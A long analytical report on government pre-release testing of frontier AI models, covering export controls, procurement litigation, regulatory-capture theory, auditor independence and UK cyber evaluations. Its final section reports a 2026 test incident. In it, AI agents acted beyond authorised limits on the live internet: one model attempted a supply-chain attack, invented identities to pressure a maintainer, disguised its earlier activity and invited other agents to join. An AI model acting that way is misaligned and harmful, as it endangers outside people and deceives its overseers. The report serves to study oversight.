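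Anthropic's own account is more specific. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, the company promised to give designated agencies expanded early access to the models and their safeguards, and to have its technical staff work alongside the evaluators. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, let them test the new safeguards it builds in response, and provide computing power for government testing. The company said these commitments combined existing work and new proposals. It had already spent ten weeks working with officials on the approach in the June 2026 order, so the export controls can't explain all of the commitments.

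Anthropic had commercial reasons to settle quickly. It had filed for a stock-market listing, and Fortune (2026) pointed out that hostility from the administration and the risk of another shutdown could both hinder it. Investors would want to know whether a government letter could shut down the company's newest product overnight.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company thought it might have to stagger the release but didn't expect anything as strict as government approval of each customer. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that the pressure for a phased launch came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy. After OpenAI told senior officials about its plans,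 Lutnick called Sam Altman, its chief executive, and warned the company not to go ahead until more agencies had signed off.

On 26 June OpenAI opened a limited preview to around 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them as trusted partners whose participation the company had "shared with the government". Altman told staff more bluntly that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis".

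OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, partners abroad and people defending computer systems. Altman made a narrower complaint in a post quoted by CNA, calling extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but saying he disliked "the government picking the customers". Choosing customers goes beyond what a test is meant to do, which is establish whether a model is dangerous, because it also determines which businesses get to use the model before their competitors. The June 2026 order provides for developers and officials to choose early partners together, but the agencies had not yet written the framework for doing so.

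The company nevertheless agreed, saying that a short preview was the "strongest path" to a wide release within weeks. According to Fortune (2026), it regarded its own case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. That seems legally correct, since OpenAI received a request and no known order. But the request came while Anthropic's models were offline, and OpenAI had good reason to think that the administration might do the same to GPT-5.6. This is what Héritier and Lehmkuhl would lead one to expect. However, a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown, so fear of the same treatment can't explain all of its cooperation.

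### The supply-chain designation

The Trump administration had already used a different power against Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and talks broke down. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February 2026 that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, and issued the formal determination on 3 March. Such a designation can keep a supplier's products out of the department's contracts, including work done by the department's contractors.

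Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled for the company on the first designation, made under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a national-security system. The court found that the designation didn't meet the statute's requirements and was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

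On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which covers manipulation by "any person". The majority held that the Pentagon didn't have to show malicious intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court considered it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation and cause deaths. The majority also found that Hegseth had acted because the contract talks failed, not because of Anthropic's public statements, although the California court had reached the opposite conclusion from the same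 facts.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Courts rarely grant such rehearings, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also thinks the dissent and the conflict with the California court improve Anthropic's chances.

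The California court's permanent injunction blocks one designation, but the other remains in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the remaining designation as an active requirement, although they have no duty to remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer tells them in writing to do so.

This dispute was about how the military may use a model, not about testing one before release. It still bears on the testing agreements, because a developer negotiating with one part of the American government has to think about what another part might do.

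The designation has also been much less effective than the export controls. Anthropic made new commitments after 18 days without its two models, but nine months after the designation it was still fighting in court and was not known to have given up either restriction. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, two months after the designation. Federal contracts matter to Anthropic, but losing the Pentagon's business evidently hurts it less than losing the whole market for a new model.

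### How a voluntary framework can become compulsory

Although the June 2026 order disclaims mandatory licensing, the law firm Ropes & Gray warned that the voluntary framework could become "de facto compliance expectations". It reasoned that widely adopted voluntary schemes tend to set the standard for everyone. A company that stays out may then face informal pressure and damage to its reputation.

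Businesses and lawyers could apply that standard without a government order. A bank might refuse to buy a model that hadn't gone through the process, or an insurer might charge more to cover it. If a model caused harm, the victims' lawyers could ask why the developer had skipped a test that its competitors took. The firm compares the framework to California's certification scheme for AI suppliers, which formally applies only to companies selling to the state but could influence what other customers expect.

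This argument depends on most developers joining, and the pressure it describes would build slowly. Kessler gave the House committee a more direct reason for developers to join. When Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the pathway in the order. On that account, the framework is voluntary, but developers who decline to join risk export controls.

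His remark is compatible with the order, which did not change export law. But it means the order's disclaimer does not protect a developer from a letter like the one of 12 June.

### The bargaining example with a state that can delay a release

In the invented example used for the developers' side, a developer that could get 6 without an agreement ended up with 7.5 out of 10, and the state with 2.5. Now suppose that the state can delay or block a launch, so that the developer can expect only 2 without an agreement, while the state can still expect 1. The surplus from cooperating is now 10 − 2 − 1 = 7, and an equal split gives:

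- Developer: 2 + 3.5 = 5.5
- State: 1 + 3.5 = 4.5

The state doesn't have to block anything to gain this extra 2. The developer only has to believe that it might. If a blocked launch is worth nothing to the developer and a free one is worth 6, a disagreement payoff of 2 corresponds to a two-in-three chance of a block:

| Chance of a block without an agreement | Developer's disagreement payoff | Developer gets | State gets |
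| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| One in three | 4 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Two in three | 2 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

A state would probably use its extra share to ask for earlier access, more of the developer's staff or a say in the launch. Anthropic's June promises are the kind of change one would expect, though nobody can say how much each is worth.

Blocking a launch can also hurt the state, which the table leaves out. The June controls took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to defend computer systems, including in allied countries. If a breakdown in negotiations leaves the state with 0 instead of 1, the surplus rises to 8 and the split becomes 6 to 4, with the state getting 4, because a threat that also hurts the state gives it less bargaining power.

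A developer can also prepare for the threat. Anthropic lost all its users of the two models because it couldn't tell Americans from foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls that check nationality. A developer with these controls could keep serving Americans under a similar order, which would raise its disagreement payoff and weaken the threat.

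### Limits on the state's power

Courts can take a power away from the government, but they are slow. Anthropic waited more than five months for the California ruling, long enough for a competitor to launch one or two new models. The D.C. Circuit also deferred to the government. Steptoe explains that the court resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake, and Mondaq reports that it treated the Pentagon's failure to follow mandatory procedures as harmless. The litigation concerns procurement law, so it doesn't settle how a court would judge the export controls, which Anthropic complied with and the government withdrew within three weeks.

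Competition with China gives the government a reason not to block a model for long. An American order doesn't restrain Chinese developers, and Anthropic's tests suggest that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could already do what had alarmed the government. Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back* reports that the controls ended just as a Chinese model matched a leading American one on important cybersecurity benchmarks. The 17 former national-security officials who supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing made a related point about the Pentagon, which was still interested in Mythos while excluding its developer. These arguments are weaker when the American model is well ahead, because blocking it then denies attackers something they can't get elsewhere, although American defenders and companies would also lose the most from a block at that point.

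The administration has also been reluctant to regulate. Concerns about competitiveness had already delayed the June 2026 order, and Lutnick presented the return of Fable 5 as a way to strengthen America's leadership in AI. Kessler told Congress that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". Developers can therefore expect any block to be short unless the danger is obvious. A short block may still win concessions, as the 18-day block in June suggests.

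Critics from both parties objected to how the administration had used its power. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies rather than pay for more enforcement. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the June order and said that letters of this type didn't require such review. Acting quickly has some merit, since an attacker could use a serious jailbreak long before officials finished writing a rule, but that doesn't explain why Lutnick gave Anthropic no reason for the order.

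Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It argued that the standard applied to Fable 5 would block almost every new frontier model, because all known safeguards have narrow weaknesses. A developer can't reliably meet such a standard, however much testing it allows.

This arbitrariness also weakens the threat. Anthropic had let American and British testers attack Fable 5 before its release, and it still lost the model three days after launch. This suggests that q in the inequality above, the chance of intervention against a company that cooperates, is far from zero. Kessler's promised "pathway" would lower q if following it protected a developer, but he didn't guarantee that it would. Published criteria for blocking a model would limit the administration's freedom to act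 but give developers a better reason to cooperate.

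## The view that independent testing needs a different institution

Critics of the voluntary agreements argue that a public tester can't be independent of developers while it relies on them for its work. They worry more about how this dependence could affect the findings than about who usually wins disputes over access. They want testers to be able to report that a model is unfit for release without risking access to the next one. The worry is reasonable, though nobody has shown that either public body has softened a result. Most of the institutions that critics propose would also replace one kind of dependence with another.

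### How dependence could soften a finding

The argument has five steps:

1. A tester needs the unreleased model, and only the developer can supply it.
2. The developer can hold back its next model without breaking any published agreement.
3. A damaging finding, especially one the public can read, makes the developer less willing to share that next model.
4. The tester knows this and so has a reason to soften its findings. Nobody has to lie. The tester can choose easier tests, describe a serious flaw in cautious words, or keep the result private.
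5. Outsiders rarely see full results, so they can't tell a softened finding from an honest one.

Good evidence supports the first two steps. British officials gave up asking for model weights in 2023 partly to keep the companies friendly, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without showing it to the UK institute and suffered no known penalty. On the fifth step, the Congressional Research Service notes that the US centre's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

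The third and fourth steps are inferences. No developer is known to have withheld a model because testers criticised the last one. Testers also have reasons to be strict, since a good result helps a developer's reputation only if people believe the testers would have reported a bad one. The pressure is probably weak when testers privately report flaws that the developer can fix, and strongest when they have to decide whether to tell the public that a model shouldn't launch.

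A tester can also depend too much on its own government. Officials at the US centre have been asked to report informally to a White House office. Even if no developer can influence a tester, its staff might still want to please a politician who favours a model's release.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the academic name for an industry's control over the body that oversees it. The idea owes most to the Chicago economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* points out that he never used the phrase there. Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and gets it designed and run mainly for its own benefit. An industry can use the state's power to coerce people to obtain subsidies, fix prices, hamper substitutes for its products, or keep out new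 rivals. Keeping out rivals is often better than a subsidy, because newcomers would enter the industry to share the subsidy. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

Voluntary testing does little to protect developers from new rivals, because a start-up can launch a model without it, but compulsory testing might protect them more. If every frontier model needed weeks of expensive evaluation, the largest companies could afford it most easily and might support the requirement for that reason. Critics who want to make testing independent by making it compulsory could therefore give these companies a stronger reason to capture it.

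Stigler tried to infer a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. In one test, he looked at the weight limits American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were higher where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. These three factors explained about half of the variation between states' limits for four-wheel trucks.

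Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object to reading purposes off effects in this way. All regulation leaves somebody better off, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some. They define capture as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, by the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should:

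- offer an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry deliberately pushed for the move, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Carpenter and Moss illustrate the need for such standards with a letter of 1892. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would satisfy the public's demand for supervision and come to share the railways' views. Scholars have often quoted the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one interested observer expected capture.

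The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture exceptionally demanding because the public interest is so hard to identify. Carpenter and Moss admit that even the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they think comes closest to meeting their standards, isn't a certain case. A definition that almost nothing satisfies could let real capture go unnoticed, but they accept this risk because they believe people allege capture far too readily.

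The case against the AI testing bodies falls well short of these standards, which are still useful even though neither body is strictly a regulator. The companies deliberately refused to hand over weights in 2023, but the testers didn't need them, so it is hard to say what the public lost. The US centre's sudden silence about its results looks more like a move away from the public interest, but nobody has shown that developers asked for it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the June 2026 order, which isn't evidence of capture either, since companies can also welcome a good policy.

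Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the state abolished or replaced the regulation. Under weak capture, industry influence makes the regulation worse, but the regulation still does more good than harm. If developers have influenced the UK institute, the capture is almost certainly weak, because the institute's work has led to repairs. That would be a reason to reform the institute rather than close it.

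### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best experimental evidence on dependent testers comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator for two years. The most polluting factories had been required to submit yearly audits since 1996. The factories in the study chose and paid private auditors, who visited three times a year to take measurements. Auditors and factories told the researchers that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), less than it cost to take the measurements.

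The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under a new system with four changes:

- Each factory had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central fund. It was 45,000 rupees in the first year, while factories under the old system reported paying an average of about 24,000.
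- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings.

For this last change, the researchers took the gap between the auditor's reading and the repeat reading for each pollutant and divided it by the standard deviation of the repeat readings. They averaged these gaps separately for water and air pollutants and combined the two averages:

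Score = (water average + air average) / 2

A score of zero meant that the two sets of readings agreed on average, and a negative score meant that the auditor had understated the pollution. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit, and 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by 80%, and its auditors reported pollution levels 50% to 70% higher than auditors under the old system did. The factories then reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties.

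Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully when the factory did not hire and pay it. Differences in honesty between firms therefore can't explain the results.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues think the changes reinforced each other. With higher pay but no repeat visits, for example, a factory could still bribe its auditor. They also warn that the findings may not apply to other industries or countries.

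The Gujarat findings apply only partly to government testing of AI. Developers don't pay the UK institute or the US centre, so the financial tie that caused the main problem in Gujarat is missing, though the testers' need for access to future models may have a similar effect. The factories also had much less freedom to refuse than AI developers do. The regulator could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, or cut off its water and electricity, though around 30% of plants in the study submitted none in a given year. Assigning testers at random works much less well if the company can turn them away.

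Measurement is another difficulty. Two teams can measure the same pollutant with the same equipment, but two teams attacking a model's safeguards may get different results because one had a better idea. A gap between their results therefore isn't necessarily a sign of dishonesty. Repeat checks would suit automated question sets best, as long as the second team tested the same version of the model.

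The experiment is much more relevant to private AI auditors hired by developers. It suggests that professional standards aren't enough to keep such auditors honest. Gujarat's old system already required qualified staff, limited auditors to three consecutive years at a plant, and threatened to strike off those who filed false reports.

### Research centres as assessors

Under the June 2026 order, the director of the NSA decides which models count as covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that because the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, no outsider with the relevant expertise can catch its mistakes. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the paper, proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres do long-term research for the government department that sponsors them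 but are not part of it. Her examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

A centre would assess the model, and federal agencies with security clearance would make the final decision. The government's programme for approving cloud services, FedRAMP, already works this way. The centres' agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so the centres don't rely on developers for money and have no stake in the result. They also have secure facilities. Liu separately proposes that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because developers and would-be partners currently can't tell who qualifies.

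The Federation of American Scientists also proposes a new centre at the Department of Commerce. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* says the centre could compete with industry for staff in a way that an ordinary government office can't. That would help with the existing US centre's staff shortage, provided Congress funded the new one.

Liu concedes that an extra assessor would take time and money, but considers the cost manageable because the centres already have contracts, staff and buildings. Time may be the bigger problem, because an assessor who started after the NSA had finished would use up much of the 30-day access period. The two would therefore have to work at the same time.

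The centres would be independent of developers but not of the Pentagon, which would sponsor them while they checked the work of one of its own agencies. Liu counts the centres' existing relationships with these agencies as an advantage, but a company in court against the Pentagon, as Anthropic is, would probably disagree. The centres would also have no more power than the NSA to make a developer hand over a model.

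### Licensed private bodies

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would give the job to private organisations overseen by the state. A legislature would create a commission to license private bodies that are technically and legally credible and independent of industry. Each body would publish safety and security standards, certify developers who chose to join, and audit them once a year. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over harm that users cause by misusing its models. It would lose that protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

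Ball defends the protection by comparing AI to the telephone network. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company just because the fraudster used a phone. He also thinks that without the protection, judges and juries who lack technical knowledge would end up writing the first real safety standards, case by case. The main objection is that the prospect of lawsuits already gives developers a reason to be careful, and the scheme would remove much of that reason in return for a certificate. The scheme is good for the public only if certification requires more care than the courts would.

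Developers would choose their own certifier, as the factories in Gujarat did, and might prefer the most lenient one. Ball's answer is to make choosing a lenient certifier risky. If the commission finds a private body negligent, it can withdraw the body's licence, and every developer certified by that body loses its legal protection. A careful developer would therefore avoid a lax certifier, because the certifier might lose its licence over another company's model.

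The threat becomes less believable as a certifier grows. If one client caused harm, a commission might hesitate to respond by exposing half the industry to lawsuits. It may also discover a certifier's negligence only after a disaster. Random repeat checks like those used in Gujarat would find lax certifiers sooner, and Ball's scheme could include such checks, since the commission would already have the power to investigate.

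Staffing would also be difficult. Ball expects some of the necessary experts to come from the developers, possibly still holding shares in them. He suggests requiring these experts to sell their shares, barring recent industry employees from certifiers' boards, and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. Each rule would make certifiers more independent but shrink an already small pool of candidates.

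In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, propose a version with a larger role for the state. The government would decide which outcomes matter, such as a low risk of biological misuse. Competing "independent verification organisations" would then design and run the tests, and the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete or it lost its independence. Hadfield and Freedman cite an Ohio bill under which a court would presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. This protects developers less than Ball's proposal does, so victims would keep more of their rights, but fewer developers might join.

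The idea comes partly from industry. Ball names an earlier paper by Hadfield and Jack Clark as one of his main inspirations, and Clark co-founded Anthropic, which the scheme would cover. By Carpenter and Moss's standards, this doesn't prove regulatory capture, but it is a good reason to check who would write the certifiers' rules.

California's legislature has considered similar ideas. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, offered certified developers a defence in court in return for oversight by state-approved private bodies. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed a state register of AI auditors. Neither bill would have required developers to submit models for government testing before release.

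### Legal duties

Parliaments could also give testers a legal right to access models, so that testing depends less on developers' goodwill. The European Union has gone furthest in doing this. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, mainly through its AI Office. Developers of models that pose systemic risks must evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and must reduce the risks. The Commission can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it if the developer's documents don't show whether it is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can also restrict a model, have it withdrawn from the European market, or fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

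The UK institute and the US centre have no such powers. Even the Act, though, doesn't make developers wait for an official test before they release a model. The developer must evaluate the model, and the Commission will probably use its own powers mostly on models already on the market.

American law requires less. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and describe how far outside evaluators took part, but the law doesn't require an outside test. In Congress, the bill from Gottheimer and Lawler would make government review compulsory, and the Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 among proposals to require evaluation of certain models before deployment. No British statute requires developers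 to give the UK institute anything.

A right of access wouldn't secure everything that developers now provide voluntarily, such as the special configurations that OpenAI built for British testers. A company that resented an order could hand over the model and give the testers no further help. A developer might also respond to the law by launching later in the country that passed it.

Legal definitions can also become outdated. Ball points out that thresholds written before "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability late in training, would have missed some models that were plainly at the frontier. He would regulate the company as a whole, so that its duties don't depend on how it trained a particular model.

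### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 borrows the language of independent auditing but creates no legal duties. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of its models' capabilities and behaviour, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity;
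- an internal team to check that the monitoring works;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government has not appointed a common auditor, and there is no single method of testing. The companies will meet regularly to work out standards themselves. Each company therefore presumably chooses and pays its own auditor, as the factories did under Gujarat's old system. Reporting to a board committee should protect an auditor from managers who want to launch on time, but the directors work for the company too. None of the four promises obliges a company to publish an audit or show it to the government.

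Auditors also do a different job from pre-release testers. They assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company could pass with badly designed controls that worked as planned. Finding out whether the model is dangerous still requires testing it.

The signatories say it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. Hadfield and Freedman would be wary of waiting, because they think voluntary self-regulation can weaken political support for binding rules by giving the appearance of accountability.

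The companies have promised to embed outside experts in their development process, which could reveal things that a test just before launch can't. An embedded evaluator could see how a model behaved during training, which internal results worried the staff, and whether the company dropped a test because the launch date was close. But the evaluator would work alongside the people under evaluation every day. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who suggest that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own results are more encouraging, because the same audit firms became more truthful under better incentives. It therefore matters who appoints the embedded evaluators, who pays them and whether the company can remove them.

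### The case for voluntary agreements

Defenders of the voluntary system can point out that it already exists. The US centre signed its first agreements less than a year after the government announced the centre. Hadfield and Freedman, who want more than voluntary agreements, accept that AI development moves in weeks and months while regulation takes years. Independence can also delay fixes, as it did after the Government Accountability Office's covert tests of four chatbots.

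Secrecy is harder to judge. A developer is more likely to show its unreleased model and the design of its safeguards to testers it trusts, and testers can't publish classified questions about weapons. But the government could publish the August framework, as advocacy groups asked Trump to do in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), without revealing any test questions. Secrecy also doesn't require a voluntary system, since the research centres that Liu proposes already handle classified work.

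The argument from expertise is stronger. The people who know most about frontier models mostly work for developers or used to, and every institution described here would have to recruit from them. Someone who helped build a company's safeguards may be the best person to break them. A strict ban on industry ties might produce testers who are independent but miss the most serious flaws.

Voluntary testers can also change their methods quickly when a new risk appears, without asking a legislature. A well-written law could allow this too. Under Hadfield and Freedman's proposal, for example, the government sets the required outcome and the verifiers choose the tests. Legislators would still have to agree on the outcome, and for AI that might mean deciding how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

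The critics' weakest point is still that there is no known case of a finding being softened, but the present secrecy would make such a case hard to detect. Governments could look for one without building a new institution. The UK institute and the US centre already test some of the same models, so each could repeat a random sample of the other's tests and publish how often the results differed.

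## What the tests have found and changed

A government test can teach officials something, lead a developer to change a model or its safeguards, or delay a release. Good public evidence shows that officials have learned from the tests and that developers have repaired safeguards because of them. No finding by the UK institute or the US centre is publicly known to have delayed a launch. Most of the evidence from 2026 comes from British tests of hacking ability, because the UK institute publishes much more than the US centre.

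### The simulated networks

The UK institute's main hacking test in spring 2026 was The Last Ones, the 32-step corporate network that it later used to test Kimi K3. The model starts with reconnaissance and must move from machine to machine until it controls the whole network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Scores were still rising when the institute stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), so a higher limit would probably have produced better results.

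OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the same network in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also scored 71.4% on the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, slightly above Mythos Preview's 68.6%. In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a second network that includes the kind of computers that run industrial equipment.

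| Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
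| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to separate models with similar success rates. A model with a true success rate of 45% would succeed three times or fewer in about a quarter of ten-attempt tests, and six times or more in about another quarter. The results on The Last Ones alone don't prove that the newer Mythos Preview was better than the April version, though its success on Cooling Tower makes that more likely. The jump on Zero Energy from no successes to success in every completed run is too large to be luck.

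The institute tested Mythos Preview before any general release, when Anthropic had offered it only to selected partners. Anthropic announced that restriction on 7 April, and there is no public evidence that the institute's results influenced it. It is unclear whether the institute tested GPT-5.5 before or after its launch, and OpenAI is not known to have changed anything because of the tests.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Help Net Security reports that the American security company SpecterOps helped build the test and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the network's defences. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, both more than twice the figures for GPT-6.2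 Astra. One standard Windows protection for stored credentials was off because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. Real attackers would often face that protection, but they would also find old and badly maintained systems that Zero Energy lacked.

OpenAI told the press that the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The institute published its results two weeks after the model's release. OpenAI said it had launched the model with stricter safeguards against riskier cyber requests and required extra vetting for wider access. It did not say that the British test had prompted either measure.

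Prime Minister Andy Burnham received the results before he called on 30 November for a clear line on human control of AI. The next day the NCSC used them to advise British organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists the advice, which included fixing vulnerabilities within hours, disconnecting systems that don't need the internet, and taking offline old systems that can't be patched. The NCSC's Peter Haigh admitted that only the urgency of the advice was new. This is the best documented case of a government learning something from a test and acting on it, and both public bodies reported it themselves.

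Such knowledge goes out of date quickly. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. At the 4.7-month rate, task length would have more than doubled in the five months the institute spent building Zero Energy.

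### The 122 runs of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An AI agent had been attacking real software projects during a routine test.

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an old simulated network with a new one. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block hacking) and left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that the testers had not authorised. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Both developers had already released these two models, at least to selected customers.

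In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that the intended victims rely on. It wrote malicious code for an open-source project, researched its maintainers, and invented several identities to pressure one of them into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the contribution, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent harmful files to real people and left public messages inviting other agents to work with it. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

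GPT-5.6 Sol did less, but OpenAI (2026) reports that the model reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public, and that it exposed a server containing attack code to the internet. The server didn't work as intended, and there is no evidence that anyone outside contacted it.

The institute found no resulting harm but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. Assuming no run involved both models, Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. This is not a reliable estimate of the model's usual rate, because the agents could pick up what earlier ones had left, so the runs were not independent. The agents also may not have known they were dealing with real people.

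The test was partly to blame. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat leaving the permitted area as the only way to succeed. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and some they couldn't, but did not explain how they could use the internet. Yet some agents left the permitted area even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. The institute had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and acknowledged that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough. It also had no system for watching the test live. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring caught it three days later.

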